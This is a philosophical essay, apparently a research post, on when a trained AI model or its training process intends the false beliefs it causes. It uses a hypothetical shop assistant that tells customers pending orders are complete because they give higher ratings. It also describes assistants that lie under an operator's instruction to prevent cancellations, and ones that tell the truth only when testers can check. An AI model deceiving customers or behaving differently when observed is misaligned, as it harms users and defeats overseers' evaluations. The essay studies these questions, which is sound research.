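With the penalty of 0.05, there is no tie. Suppose the developer guarantees the false belief by sending the convincing text message from the warehouse to every customer whose order is pending, then collects new ratings and retrains the assistant. Honesty now averages 1.00 and reassurance still averages 0.99, so training selects the honest policy. Because guaranteeing the belief changed the policy, the retraining process behaviourally intended that belief.

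As a check, the developer could guarantee the belief only for customers whose orders are complete. Reassurance would still average 0.99 and honesty 0.88, while calling every order pending would average only 0.84, so training would select reassurance again. The process therefore intended the belief only in the pending cases, which agrees with the earlier calculation from utilities. In practice, noise in the ratings could hide an advantage as small as 0.01, so the developer might have to repeat the training several times.

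The developer must also collect new ratings rather than reuse the old reward model. That model learned from customers whose beliefs depended on the assistant's replies, so it would still give "complete" a high score. Retraining with it would produce the reassuring policy again, and the test would not detect the intention.

Kenton and colleagues discuss a similar problem with recommender systems. One of them, Tom Everitt, had earlier proposed, with other colleagues, rewarding a recommender for the clicks that a model of the user predicts instead of for actual clicks, so that it would have no incentive to change the user's opinions. But if the developers built that model from data about past users, a change in how people respond to recommendations would change the model and therefore the recommendation policy. The system as a whole would still adapt to the way it influences people. Similarly,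 the system that adapts in the order example has to include the customers who give the ratings, because an optimisation algorithm with a fixed reward model would not respond to a change in what customers believe.

### Telling the order assistant

Now suppose the developer does not change the weights. The customer writes that the warehouse has texted her to say her order is complete, and that she will rely on the text whatever the assistant says.

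One possible assistant always replies "complete" when a customer asks about an order, whatever else her message says. Its policy is the same with and without the guarantee, so by Ward and colleagues' formula it did not intend the customer's belief. Like the thermostat, it cannot detect that its output now has a different effect.

Another assistant, trained on the same ratings, gives ordinary customers the same replies but reads the whole conversation. This time it detects that a false reply would gain nothing. If it also has a slight preference for accuracy, which the penalty encouraged, it replies "pending". Because its behaviour changes, the same formula implies that it intended to give earlier customers a false belief when it told them their pending orders were complete.

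| What adapts | Usual reply to a pending order | Reply with the belief guaranteed | Behavioural intention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining with new ratings | "complete" | "pending" | Yes |
| Fixed rule, told in conversation | "complete" | "complete" | No |
| Context-reading model, told in conversation | "complete" | "pending" | Yes |

All three rows use the same formula and differ only in the oracle. The training process intends the false belief whichever assistant it produces, but of the assistants, only the one that reads context intends it.

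One changed reply would still be weak evidence, because the customer's message shows she has been misinformed and an assistant might reply "pending" only to correct her. The developer could compare this conversation with one in which she mentions the same text but says she will believe the assistant over it. Her belief again depends on the reply, so an assistant that is trying to make her believe "complete" should say "complete" again, while one that was only correcting her mistake would say "pending" both times.

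Chance can also change a reply, because language models often choose their words by random sampling. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, argues that a model's preference lies in how it scores the possible replies before sampling, since a model that strongly favours the truth will occasionally produce a falsehood by chance. The developer should therefore compare the probability of "complete" in the two conversations rather than one sampled reply from each.

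### Can a fixed rule have intentions?

It may seem too generous to say that the fixed rule intended nothing when the assistant reliably misleads people. In *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality*, Ashton and Franklin (2025) defend a view on which such an assistant can have intentions. They discuss model-free agents, which learn by trial and error and, once trained, simply look up what to do in each situation. They compare this lookup to "System 1", the fast, intuitive thinking described in some psychological theories, although they note that psychologists dispute the division of thought into two systems.

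According to Ashton and Franklin, an agent can act intentionally without planning. They use Duff's definition, under which a person acts with the intention of bringing about a result if she wants the result, believes her action might bring it about, and acts because of that belief. An agent's reward function could take the place of wanting. Training makes actions that have led to reward more probable, and this could take the place of the belief and its influence on what the agent does. Ashton and Franklin concede that this may stretch the word "belief" too far, because a model-free agent cannot predict the effects of its actions.

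Ashton and Franklin's comparison with human habits avoids some of this difficulty. They cite the philosopher Markus Schlosser, who argues that a habitual action can be intentional even if the person does not think about it at the time, as long as she consciously formed a relevant intention in the past. For a model-free agent, the closest equivalent to that earlier point is training. Ashton and Franklin argue that we should judge an agent's intent by the means it used to form its strategy, which in this case are its training data or the environment that generated them. They therefore offer the "possible conclusion" that model-free agents are intentional only in conjunction with their training environment.

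This is close to Kenton and colleagues' result about the thermostat, but the evidence for it would be different. Kenton and colleagues' account depends on what training would have produced in another environment, so testing it takes an experiment or a good estimate of how one would turn out. Ashton and Franklin direct an investigator to the environment where the agent actually learned. This is useful when retraining the system is impractical, but old ratings, like records of past conversations, can't be used to separate the effect of the belief from the effect of the reply's tone.

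Ashton and Franklin's argument also applies less well to language models than to simpler agents. Developers may fine-tune a language model with a model-free algorithm, but the model has already learned from text how people respond to what they read. When asked, it can correctly say what a customer will believe after reading that her order is complete. Its intentions, if it has any, may therefore not exist only in combination with its training environment.

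### Language models as oracles

Ward and colleagues argue that a deployed language model can be a policy oracle in its own right. Their example is OpenAI's GPT-4, which adapted its behaviour to its prompt fairly robustly across tasks such as programming, mathematics and translation. They conclude that it was "arguably" an approximately robustly optimal oracle, so Theorem 14 applied to it approximately. They also cite a result by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt that an approximately optimal oracle must encode an approximate causal model of its environment. If that result applies to language models, having a causal model would help them meet the requirement that an agent foresee the results of its actions.

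Kenton and colleagues' account of people supports this argument. They classify people as agents because people usually adapt when they learn that their actions have new consequences, and they note that natural language makes it easy to tell people about those consequences. A language model, unlike a thermostat, can also be told about them in natural language.

Whether the assistant has changed its policy depends on how we draw the causal model. If we treat the customer's message as one more observation, the policy is unchanged and the model has not adapted. Its weights and its mapping from contexts to replies are the same, and it has given a different output for a different input, as a thermostat does when the temperature falls. If we treat the message as a signal that the assistant's environment has changed, then its rule for the rest of the conversation has changed from always saying "complete"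 to reporting the true status. I find the second description more useful for questions about intention. The first would also rule out adaptation in people, because we could describe a person as one fixed function from everything that ever happens to her to everything she does.

Narrow adaptation is a harder problem. The training data may have included customers who had already heard from the warehouse, and the assistant may have learned a separate habit for them. Its switch to "pending" would then be one more fixed response. Robust optimality requires a good policy under every intervention, so the developer should try changes that training never covered. For example, the developer could tell the assistant that customers now give higher ratings when they believe their orders are pending, because they can still cancel them. A memorised exception would not help the assistant adapt to this change,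 but an assistant that pursued ratings would start calling completed orders pending. An assistant that aimed only to reassure people would not, so the developer needs to try several different changes to work out what an assistant is pursuing.

### Measuring goal-directedness

Researchers have begun to measure how consistently language models pursue goals that they receive in a prompt. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate this from ability by comparing a model's performance with what it could achieve if it used its abilities fully:

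goal-directedness = (actual − random) / (full use of abilities − random)

In one task, a model has to build the highest possible tower from two blocks, which it can measure any number of times with a noisy instrument. If random choices gave towers of 15 cm on average, full use of the model's abilities gave 17 cm, and its actual towers averaged 16.5 cm, its goal-directedness would be 0.75. To estimate the 17 cm figure, Everitt and colleagues gave each model the measuring task on its own and simulated the towers it would have built with the same accuracy.

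Most of the models tested in March and April 2025 fell short of full goal-directedness, often because they took too few measurements. Encouraging prompts helped only a little. Newer models may do better, but the result shows why the word "approximately" matters in Ward and colleagues' claim. A model that doesn't fully pursue its goal may fail to adapt when an outcome is guaranteed, even if that outcome was part of its reason for acting.

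Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, ran something closer to the test for intention. They had GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model, navigate small mazes presented as text. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When they removed the door, which made the key useless, the model picked it up in only 17% of runs. The weights didn't change, so the deployed model itself had adapted in most runs, which suggests that it had fetched the key to get through the door.

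However, the model did not fully adapt. Without the door, 75% of its non-optimal moves still went towards the key. In another maze, which had two equally short routes, it picked up a useless key on one of them in 67.3% of runs. The second condition of Theorem 14 concerns such ties, and the model's attraction to keys seems to have settled this one. An investigator who saw only that maze might conclude that the model wanted the key for some purpose.

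Arghal and colleagues also decoded a rough map of the maze from the network's internal activity, and the model's moves were broadly consistent with that map. This is better evidence of foresight than behaviour alone, but information can be present in a network without influencing what it does. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) addresses this by checking whether a model's actions fit its estimated beliefs and inferred preferences, again in a text-based grid, and reports a gap between the actions and what those beliefs and preferences would predict. The order assistant's developer would therefore need to find a representation of the customer's false belief and also show that changing that representation changes the reply.

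A frozen policy can count as goal-directed even if it never adapts. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) proposes a measure based on how well we can predict a system's behaviour by assuming that it maximises some utility, and applies this measure directly to given policies. The fixed-rule order assistant could do well on such a measure, since assuming that it maximises the score predicts every reply it gives. But this would not show that the assistant would reply differently if the customer's belief were guaranteed.

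Even clear evidence that a model adapts to its context does not establish where its goal came from. Shkolnikov compares a language model to a person who reads out a misleading script that someone else wrote, and argues that a model can be sensitive to the benefits of misleading people without having originated the strategy. In his experiments on two families of open-weight models, changing what the recipient knew changed the model's preference for a deceptive answer, but he does not think this establishes that the model is an agent in the deception. But his definition of deceit allows the objective to come from outside the system. An employee who adopts her employer's plan to mislead customers intends to mislead them, even though she did not devise the plan. Similarly, the context-reading assistant could have acquired its aim entirely from training and still intend the customer to believe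 something false. In that case, both the assistant and the process that trained it would have the intention.

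## When do the two levels give different verdicts?

Under both the policy-level and action-level tests, the order assistant intended the customer's false belief when her order was pending. The verdicts match because expected utility is a sum over contexts. The same argument applies to many other systems, and it also shows which assumptions must fail for a policy and one of its actions to get different verdicts.

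### When the verdicts agree

A policy's expected utility is a weighted sum. For each observation o, we multiply its probability by the expected utility of π(o), the action that the policy takes after it, and then add up the results:

EU(π) = Σ P(o) × EU(π(o), given o)

Suppose we can choose the action for each observation freely, without affecting the other actions or their payoffs. If a policy took a suboptimal action after an observation with positive probability, replacing that action with a better one would raise one term of the sum and leave the rest unchanged. An optimal policy therefore takes an optimal action after every such observation. Conversely, a policy that takes the best action after every observation maximizes the sum.

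Lim and Park (2026), in *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions*, state the freedom requirement precisely: if two rules are available, any rule that follows the first for some observations and the second for the others must be available too. They study decision-makers who abandon their own rules, such as a regulator that publishes its conditions for approving drugs and then, after seeing the trial data, rejects a drug that meets them all. Someone who maximises expected utility, starting from a single set of probabilities and updating them on the data, never has a reason to abandon their rule in this way.

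The two levels agree on intentions as well as on optimal choices. The reassuring and honest policies differ only for pending orders, so the gap between their average utilities is 0.2 times the gap in utility between their replies to a pending order. If we guarantee the false belief, the honest option scores higher by 0.05 on a single reply and by 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01 on the whole policy. Multiplying by 0.2 cannot change which option scores higher, so guaranteeing the belief removes the reason for the policy exactly when it removes the reason for the reply. This holds only if both tests use the same utilities and compare policies that differ only in that one context.

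The argument also relies on averages, and it can fail for an agent that prepares for the worst case. Grünwald and Halpern (2014), in *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities*, discuss two tosses of a fair coin, where the second may depend on the first in an unknown way. Before the first toss, the second has a 50% chance of landing heads. After it, that chance could be anything from 0 to 100%. Suppose a ticket costs 0.4 and pays 1 if the second toss lands heads. A cautious gambler would plan to buy it whatever the first toss showed, because her expected profit is 0.1 however the tosses are related. After seeing the first toss, she no longer wants the ticket, because the worst case is now a certain loss of 0.4. As Grünwald and Halpern note, this reversal cannot happen with a single probability distribution. A developer who trained a model for its worst-case score could therefore end up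 with a policy whose replies make little sense individually.

### One rule for different customers

Some customers look up their order after talking to the assistant. Suppose that falsely telling a customer her order is complete gains 0.5 compared with the truth if she doesn't check, and loses 1.0 if she does. If 10% of customers check, the best policy would tell them the truth and mislead the other 90%, for an average gain of 0.45. An assistant that has to treat everyone alike gains 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 1.0 = 0.35 by misleading them all, so training selects the false reply. The beliefs of the customers who don't check explain why training selected this rule. The reply loses 1.0 with a customer who checks, so no gain explains why the assistant gave it to her.

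Ward and colleagues' policy-level definition captures part of this difference because it ascribes intentions separately for each setting. If the customers who do not check were guaranteed to hold the false belief, honesty would gain 0.45, which is more than 0.35. The policy therefore intends the false belief in those settings, and the minimality condition excludes the customers who check.

A network may share a rule in this way because it cannot store a separate response for every situation. In *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* (2019), Naik, Shariff and colleagues contrast this with a table that has an entry for each state. Richard Bellman and Stuart Dreyfus proved in 1959 that, with such a table, a single policy has the highest value in every state. With a more compact representation, one policy may be better in some states and another in others, so choosing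 between them requires weights on the states. In the never-ending tasks that Naik and colleagues consider, the usual objective doesn't supply these weights. For conversations that end with a score, the weights come from how often each kind of customer appears. The aim is then to find the best policy that the network can represent, as *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) puts it.

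The reply that one customer receives can therefore depend on how many other customers checked their orders during training. If half of them had checked, the false reply would have lost 0.25 on average, and training would have selected the truthful one. The two policies score equally when one customer in three checks.

Game theorists study a similar problem with an absent-minded driver, who cannot remember whether she has already passed the first of two exits. *On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (2023) represents her with one decision rule for both exits, because she cannot tell them apart. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a version with three identical decision points. Leaving at the third is worth 10, never leaving is worth 1, and leaving earlier is worth nothing. A player who continues with probability c each time can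 expect 10c²(1 − c) + c³, which peaks at about 1.83 when c is about 0.74. Her best rule makes her leave at the first point 26% of the time, even though that is worth nothing, because the same rule gives her a chance of leaving at the third.

However, leaving is not a mistake given what she knows. Tewolde and colleagues also describe a test in which the player considers deviating once and keeping to her strategy everywhere else, and the best overall strategy always passes it. The order assistant is in the same position if nothing in its network represents whether a customer will check. Given its own information, the false reply is worth 0.35 more than the truth with every customer, so the two levels agree. They disagree only if the network represents that this customer will check, perhaps because she has said so, and the shared rule does not use that information. A disagreement that appears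 only when an investigator adds facts the network lacks does not count, because the formal definitions use the agent's own beliefs.

### Customers who learn the policy

The original example assumed that customers believe the assistant however often it is wrong. Suppose instead that they learn from experience and stop relying on an assistant that calls every order complete, so "complete" earns 0.7 instead of 1. The reassuring policy then averages 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × (0.7 − 0.05) = 0.69. An honest assistant keeps its customers' trust and still averages 0.88, so a process that compares whole policies selects the honest policy.

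In any single conversation, a lie would still earn more than the truth, because one lie hardly changes what customers in general expect. When a customer who trusts the assistant has a pending order, the truth earns 0.40 and a false "complete" earns 0.95. The weighted sum no longer separates into independent terms, because the value of "complete" in one conversation depends on the policy's answers to other customers.

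At the policy level, the assistant is honest because its policy affects whether customers trust it. If customers were certain to trust it whatever its policy, reassurance would average 0.99 again and honesty would lose its advantage. At the action level, nothing in the conversation explains why the assistant gives a truthful reply that scores 0.55 less than a lie. An assistant that chose each reply for its effect on that conversation's score would lie, and it would intend the customer to believe something false. Therefore, only an assistant that does not choose its replies this way can keep the honest policy.

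Economists call this problem dynamic inconsistency. A plan that is best in advance stops being best when the time comes to carry it out. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, give the example of a government that does not want houses on a flood plain. If people build there anyway, the government's best option is then to protect them with dams and levees. People foresee this and build, though they would have stayed away if they had expected no protection. Similarly, once someone has invented a product, refusing her a patent makes it cheaper for everyone, but a government known to do this would discourage future inventors.

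Kydland and Prescott also show that, in their two-period model, choosing the best action at each step gives the best overall plan only if the later policy doesn't affect people's earlier decisions, or if those decisions don't affect the final result. The order assistant meets neither condition, because its policy affects customers' trust and their trust affects its score. *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) avoids the inconsistency in one of its settings by assuming that announcements don't affect what the private sector expects.

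Someone who foresees her later choices but cannot bind herself has to plan around them. If an assistant were going to lie whenever lying was advantageous, customers would learn to expect it, and the best it could achieve would be 0.69, which is 0.19 less than it could achieve by committing to honesty. Philosophers disagree about whether it is rational to keep such a commitment when breaking it would be advantageous, but a frozen policy that never recalculates will keep it anyway.

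Training can fail to produce the honest policy even when it is the better one. Suppose the developer deploys an honest assistant and repeatedly retrains it on the latest ratings. Customers who trust the assistant rate reassurance above honesty, 0.99 to 0.88, so the first round of retraining selects the reassuring policy. Customers then become distrustful, and "complete" is now rated 0.7 under either policy. Honesty would average 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.64 and reassurance 0.69, so the next round keeps the reassuring policy.

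*Performative Prediction* (2020) describes this difference for models whose predictions change the world they are predicting. A model is performatively stable if no other model does better on the data its deployment produces. It is performatively optimal if no other model would do better when each is judged on the data its own deployment produces. In the order example, reassurance is stable and honesty is optimal. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) adds that, under certain assumptions, the stable model is a good approximation to the optimal one. In this example the approximation is poor, because the stable model misleads every customer with a pending order.

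Value-based learners estimate how much reward each action will bring and favour the actions with the highest estimates. In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues prove that such a learner cannot settle on a policy unless it is ratifiable, which means that each of its actions is best given that the agent follows that policy. Honesty is not ratifiable here, because lying brings more reward as long as customers trust the assistant. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) cites the result as a reason to evaluate policies more directly. The same customers and scores can therefore produce an honest assistant or a deceptive one, so an investigator needs to know what the training process compared.

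### A change after training

The reason for a policy can also disappear while the policy continues. Suppose that after training, the shop starts to display each order's status beside the chat, and customers believe the display. A false reply about a pending order would now earn 0.4 − 0.05 = 0.35, and a true one would earn 0.40. Honesty would average 0.88 and reassurance 0.87. But the developer isn't retraining the assistant, so if it follows a fixed rule, it keeps calling pending orders complete.

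The false belief still explains why training selected this rule, but it cannot explain the reply to today's customer, who will not form that belief whatever the assistant tells her. Ward and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about a game-playing agent rewarded in training for collecting a coin. The agent kept heading for the end of the level after researchers put the coin directly in front of it, so Ward and colleagues infer that it had not intended to get the coin.

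A policy-level verdict must therefore specify when the training took place. In the original training environment, the process intended people to believe, falsely, that a pending order was complete. If the developer retrained the assistant now, the process would select honesty and would no longer intend that belief. In Kenton and colleagues' terms, the display is a post-policy intervention for the deployed assistant and becomes a pre-policy one only when the developer retrains the assistant.

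The earlier verdict remains useful for prediction. If the display breaks, customers will start to believe the false replies again, even though the assistant hasn't changed. An investigator who tested the assistant only while the display was working would find that its replies misled no one and might conclude that it was harmless. An assistant that had the display's status in its context could instead tell the truth while the display worked and lie when it failed.

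### A goal from the prompt

The operator, the company that deploys a model, can also give it a goal that training never selected for. Suppose the penalty for a false statement during training had been 0.7 instead of 0.05. Reassurance would have averaged 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.86, so training would have selected honesty, which averaged 0.88. The operator then prompts the assistant to prevent cancellations. Customers who believe their order is complete never cancel, but 30% of those who know it is pending do.

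Suppose the assistant adopts this goal but keeps a slight reluctance, worth 0.05, to make false statements. Lying about a pending order is then worth 0.95 to it, and telling the truth is worth 0.70. If the customer were certain to hold the false belief anyway, telling the truth would be worth 1.00, and the assistant would no longer lie. At the action level, the assistant therefore intends the customer to believe something false. At the policy level, false beliefs about orders do not explain why training selected this model, because the replies that caused them lowered its score.

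The agreement result does not apply here because it covers only observations that had a positive probability in training. If training never included a prompt like this one, the assistant's reply to it contributed nothing to the average score, so training did not select for or against that reply.

Training selected the model for a general willingness to adopt goals from a prompt. This explains how the operator's goal came to influence the assistant, and why the assistant lies when following this instruction. But training would still have favoured that willingness if customers had held the same false beliefs whatever the assistant told them, because following instructions would still have been useful. Producing the false belief was part of this particular goal, not something training selected for.

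Ward and colleagues tested for prompted goals by telling GPT-4 to make the user say "banana" once. When the user asked what to have for breakfast, the model hinted at a long yellow fruit. If the user had already suggested a banana, it agreed, but if the user suggested an apple, it kept hinting at a banana. In another conversation, they told the model that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", and it steered the user towards "monkey" first and then "banana". It seems very unlikely that OpenAI's training had selected GPT-4 for making people say "banana", so the prompt explains these intentions much better.

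These were demonstrations in single conversations, and a changed reply can mislead the investigator. In another of Ward and colleagues' tests, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, then refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Applied mechanically, the behavioural definition implies that the model had intended to teach him. But the model may not have recognised what the instructions were for until he mentioned C-4. Or the mention may have shifted its priority from helping to avoiding harm. In that case, Ward and colleagues suggest, the first translation may have been intentional after all. An investigator should therefore guarantee the outcome in several ways, including some that don't mention it so plainly.

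### Selection and adaptation together

Training may or may not have selected a system for causing a false belief, and the system may or may not adapt in context, so there are four possible combinations. All four assistants in the table tell a customer that her pending order is complete. The warm-toned one does so because raters liked its cheerful style, and its cheerful replies in training happened to be the ones that called orders complete.

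| | Adapts in context | Does not adapt in context |
|---|---|---|
| **Training selected for the false belief** | Context-reading order assistant. Policy level: intended. Action level: intended. | Fixed-rule order assistant. Policy level: intended. Action level: not intended. |
| **Training did not select for the false belief** | Honestly trained assistant with a prompt to prevent cancellations. Policy level: not intended. Action level: intended. | Warm-toned assistant. Policy level: not intended. Action level: not intended. |

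We get the policy-level verdicts by retraining with the false belief guaranteed, and the action-level verdicts by guaranteeing the belief in the conversation. For the fixed-rule assistant, the action-level verdict also depends on which definition of intent we use. The table gives the verdict under the behavioural definition. Under the utility-based definition, the assistant did intend the belief, if we treat the training score as the instance's own utility. The two definitions can disagree here because an assistant that never adapts is not a robustly optimal oracle.

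The fixed-rule assistant should be the easiest of the four to predict. It will keep saying "complete" to customers who already know the truth, and it will not invent a delivery date for a customer who doubts the claim. Arguing with it won't change this, but retraining it on different ratings should.

The context-reading assistant can be expected to stop lying when a lie gains nothing and to find new ways to mislead people when the old ones fail. This makes its record in tests less reliable, because it may tell the truth whenever the tester can see the order's status. If a developer retrained it to stop saying "complete", it might switch to "nearly ready" if that produced the same belief and the same ratings.

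The operator's prompt is the best predictor of whether the assistant given that prompt will deceive customers. Removing the instruction should restore honest replies, while a different instruction could lead the assistant to create false beliefs about refunds or prices. Retraining it in a setting where customers' beliefs about their orders stay the same whatever it says would not address the problem, because training never selected the model for producing those beliefs. The developer would have to train it on prompts that call for deception and penalise it for complying.

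The warm-toned assistant and the fixed-rule assistant could produce identical transcripts, and neither would change its reply if a customer said she would believe the warehouse's text message regardless. But they would respond differently to retraining. If the developer ensured that customers would hold the false belief whatever the assistant said, and retrained both assistants on new ratings, the fixed-rule assistant would become honest, while the warm-toned one would keep calling pending orders complete. The warm-toned assistant would become honest if the developer trained it on truthful replies that were as cheerful as the false ones, since the truthful replies would earn the same ratings without the penalty for a false statement.

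## Does an act inherit the purpose for which its policy was selected?

Training selected the fixed-rule order assistant because customers believed its false replies. Under the behavioural definition, the assistant still does not intend any particular customer to believe a false reply, since it would reply the same way even if her belief were guaranteed. One reason to doubt this result is that people often act out of habit on intentions they formed long ago, and we rarely accept their lack of thought as an excuse. If a person's acts can inherit the purpose of her policy in this way, perhaps a trained policy's outputs can too.

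### Old intentions and present acts

Suppose the shop employs a human clerk instead. In January she decides to tell every customer that their order is complete, because customers who believe this give her high ratings. By June she says it automatically, without thinking about ratings or what customers believe. Most people would say that she deceives her customers in June as much as she did in January. The account of habit that Ashton and Franklin take from Schlosser supports this judgment, because she consciously formed the intention in the past.

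John Searle's *Intentionality* (1983) distinguishes a prior intention, which a person forms before she acts, from an intention in action, which she has while acting. Normally the prior intention causes the intention in action, which causes her body to move. An act can also be intentional without a prior intention of its own. For example, a driver who has decided to go to the office changes gear intentionally on the way, although he never planned that gear change.

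On Searle's account, however, an act does not automatically inherit the purpose for which its policy was selected. When Louis accidentally ran over the uncle he was on his way to kill, his prior intention helped to cause the death, but it never produced an intention in action to kill the man in front of the car. The clerk's decision in January therefore makes her June reply deceptive only if something in her still works as an aim while she speaks. If the shop abolished ratings and she soon stopped saying "complete", the aim was probably still there.

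Bratman gives policies a similar role. On his view, someone with a policy of wearing a seat belt notices that she is about to drive and forms an intention to buckle up now. She doesn't weigh the risk of a crash again, because her policy has settled the matter, though she can make an exception in an emergency. The policy explains the act, and her reasons for the policy explain why she has it. But every step in this explanation depends on her intentions, and she has to recognise that the policy applies.

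### Acts under a rule

Rawls (1955) argues in *Two Concepts of Rules* that the purpose of a practice can differ from the reason for an act that falls under it. In his example, a son asks his father why J went to jail yesterday, and the father answers that J robbed a bank and a court found him guilty. If the son asks why people put other people in jail at all, the father answers that it protects good people from bad people. The judge who sentenced J had to consider what J had done, while the legislator who wrote the law had to consider what it would do for society.

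Rawls uses this distinction to defend utilitarianism, which judges institutions by their effects on people's welfare. E. F. Carritt had objected that utilitarianism would justify hanging an innocent man if this would deter a wave of cruel crimes. Rawls replies that one must evaluate "telishment", his name for the whole institution that would give officials this power. People living under it would never know whether a convict was guilty, and they would fear being punished while innocent themselves. Such an institution is very unlikely to benefit anyone, so a rule against hanging the innocent serves the purpose of punishment better than letting officials pursue that purpose case by case.

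Deterrence explains why the law exists and, through the law, why J is in jail, but a judge who follows the law need not aim at deterrence. If training relates to a reply as a legislature relates to a prison sentence, the customer's false belief explains the assistant's reply but is not the assistant's reason for giving it.

The comparison depends on what kind of rule training produces. Rawls contrasts rules that define a practice with rules that summarise how people have decided similar cases. In baseball, the rules define what a strike is. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, a batter who asks for a fourth strike is, most charitably, asking what the rules are. A summary rule is more like a rule of thumb. It saves people from judging each new case by its effects, because they have already judged many similar cases that way.

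The assistant's rule looks like a summary rule, because it condenses the ratings of many earlier replies. This supports the view that its acts inherit the purpose for which the rule was selected, since an act under a summary rule has the same purpose as the decisions the rule replaces. But unlike a person following a rule of thumb, the fixed-rule assistant cannot go back to the rule's purpose when a case is unusual.

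### Reasons for the policy that are not reasons for the act

*The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka, 1983) describes a case where a person has an excellent reason to form an intention and no reason to carry it out. A billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but have no lasting effects. A reliable brain scanner will check for the intention at midnight, and if you have it, the money will be in your account the next morning. You are then free to change your mind. The contract forbids tricks, such as hiring a hypnotist to implant the intention or a hitman to kill you if you don't drink.

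You know that by tomorrow afternoon you will either have the money or not, and drinking the toxin will only make you ill. Since you can foresee that you will have no reason to drink it, it seems that you can't sincerely intend to. According to *So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?*, philosophers widely, though not universally, agree that ordinary rational people could not form the intention just by deciding to. Kavka concludes that intentions are dispositions to act that are based on reasons for acting. A reward for intending to drink is not a reason to drink.

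An act can be unable to serve the purpose for which its policy was adopted. Kavka's *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (1978) considers a nation that can probably prevent a terrible attack only by intending to retaliate against innocent people if the attack comes. The nation adopts this policy to prevent the attack, but if the attack comes anyway, retaliation can't prevent it.

David Gauthier thinks a reason for a plan can extend to the acts it requires. On his view, a rational person compares her whole plan with what she could have expected without it. Forming the intention and then drinking the toxin leaves her a million dollars richer and ill for a day, which is much better than turning the offer down. He concludes that it is rational for her both to adopt the plan and to carry it out.

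Bratman rejects this. He argues that by the afternoon the agent controls only whether she drinks the toxin, and the plan's earlier advantages give her no reason to make herself ill. He distinguishes the toxin from the wine by asking how the agent will feel once the plan is over. The diner who refuses a second glass will be glad that he kept to his policy, while someone who drinks the toxin will wish that she had poured it away. Mele (1996), in *Rational Intentions and the Toxin Puzzle*, also criticises Gauthier's attempt to connect rationally forming an intention with rationally acting on it, and a related proposal by Edward McClennen.

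Another possibility is that a person could somehow form the intention and then drink intentionally, with no reason to do so. Mele's *Intentions, Reasons, and Beliefs* points out that philosophers could then no longer define an intentional act as one done for a reason. That would also be a problem for formal definitions that identify an intention by finding the reason for a choice.

Kavka's toxin puzzle applies to the order assistant's truthful policy but not to its reassuring one. When customers learn the assistant's policy, a truthful reply about a pending order is like drinking the toxin, because honesty is advantageous as a policy but not in that conversation. On Bratman's view, the policy's advantage is no reason to give the reply. The reassuring policy's advantage consists of the false beliefs that individual replies produce, so each reply about a pending order serves the purpose for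 which training selected the policy. Kavka's argument doesn't rule out that such a reply inherits the policy's purpose, but whether it does depends on how a purpose could exist when nobody adopted the policy.

### Purposes without a chooser

Ruth Millikan developed an account of such purposes in *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984). A trait's proper function is, roughly, the effect that explains why organisms have it. Hearts pump blood and make a noise, but only pumping helped ancestors survive and reproduce, so only pumping is a heart's proper function. A trait can have a proper function that it rarely performs. For example, the proper function of sperm is to fertilise eggs, even though most sperm never do.

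The philosopher of biology Justin Garson holds that claims about functions are causal explanations. When biologists say that the function of a zebra's stripes is to deter biting flies, they often mean to explain why zebras have stripes. Such an explanation looks impossible, because stripes have to exist before they can deter anything. *The Strangeness of Functions* calls this the problem of backwards causation and proposes to solve it by appealing to selection. Today's zebras have stripes because stripes on earlier zebras deterred flies.

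The same solution shows how selection differs from intention. Selection uses past effects to produce a pattern that looks like foresight. The beliefs of customers during training explain the assistant's reply to today's customer. Today's customer forms her own belief after the reply, so that belief can't explain it. When a person lies, the belief she hopes to produce also comes later, but she already has a representation of it, which can cause her to speak.

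An act may also be new. The assistant could tell a customer that her "hand-painted kettle" is complete even though that phrase never appeared in training. Millikan explains such cases with derived proper functions. A chameleon's skin has the function of matching whatever the chameleon sits on. If it sits on an unusual pattern, its new colouring has the function of matching that pattern, even if no chameleon has ever looked like that. Roloff's *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions* defends this idea against the objection from Garson and others that selection can't give functions to traits that first appear during an individual's lifetime. If Roloff is right, the sentence about the kettle has the function of making this customer believe that her order is complete. This is the clearest sense in which an act can inherit a purpose from a selected policy.

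### Dennett's vending machine

Dennett (1988), in *Evolution, Error and Intentionality*, asks where such purposes come from and how precise they are. He imagines a drinks machine, made in the United States, with a device that accepts quarters. When someone inserts a coin of the right size and weight, the device enters a state called Q. Q means something like "this is a US quarter", so the device makes a mistake if it enters Q when someone inserts a metal slug. The device counts as a detector of quarters rather than slugs because its designers, owners and users intend it to detect quarters, not because of anything inside it.

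Someone then ships the machine to Panama, where the quarter-balboa is a legal coin that such machines can't distinguish from a US quarter. The machine works as before, but a US quarter now counts as a slug. Dennett considers what Q means the first time a customer inserts a quarter-balboa. If the local Pepsi-Cola franchise chose the machine for its ability to detect quarter-balboas, it correctly detects one. If the machine arrived by accident, its first acceptance means nothing until somebody decides to use the machine.

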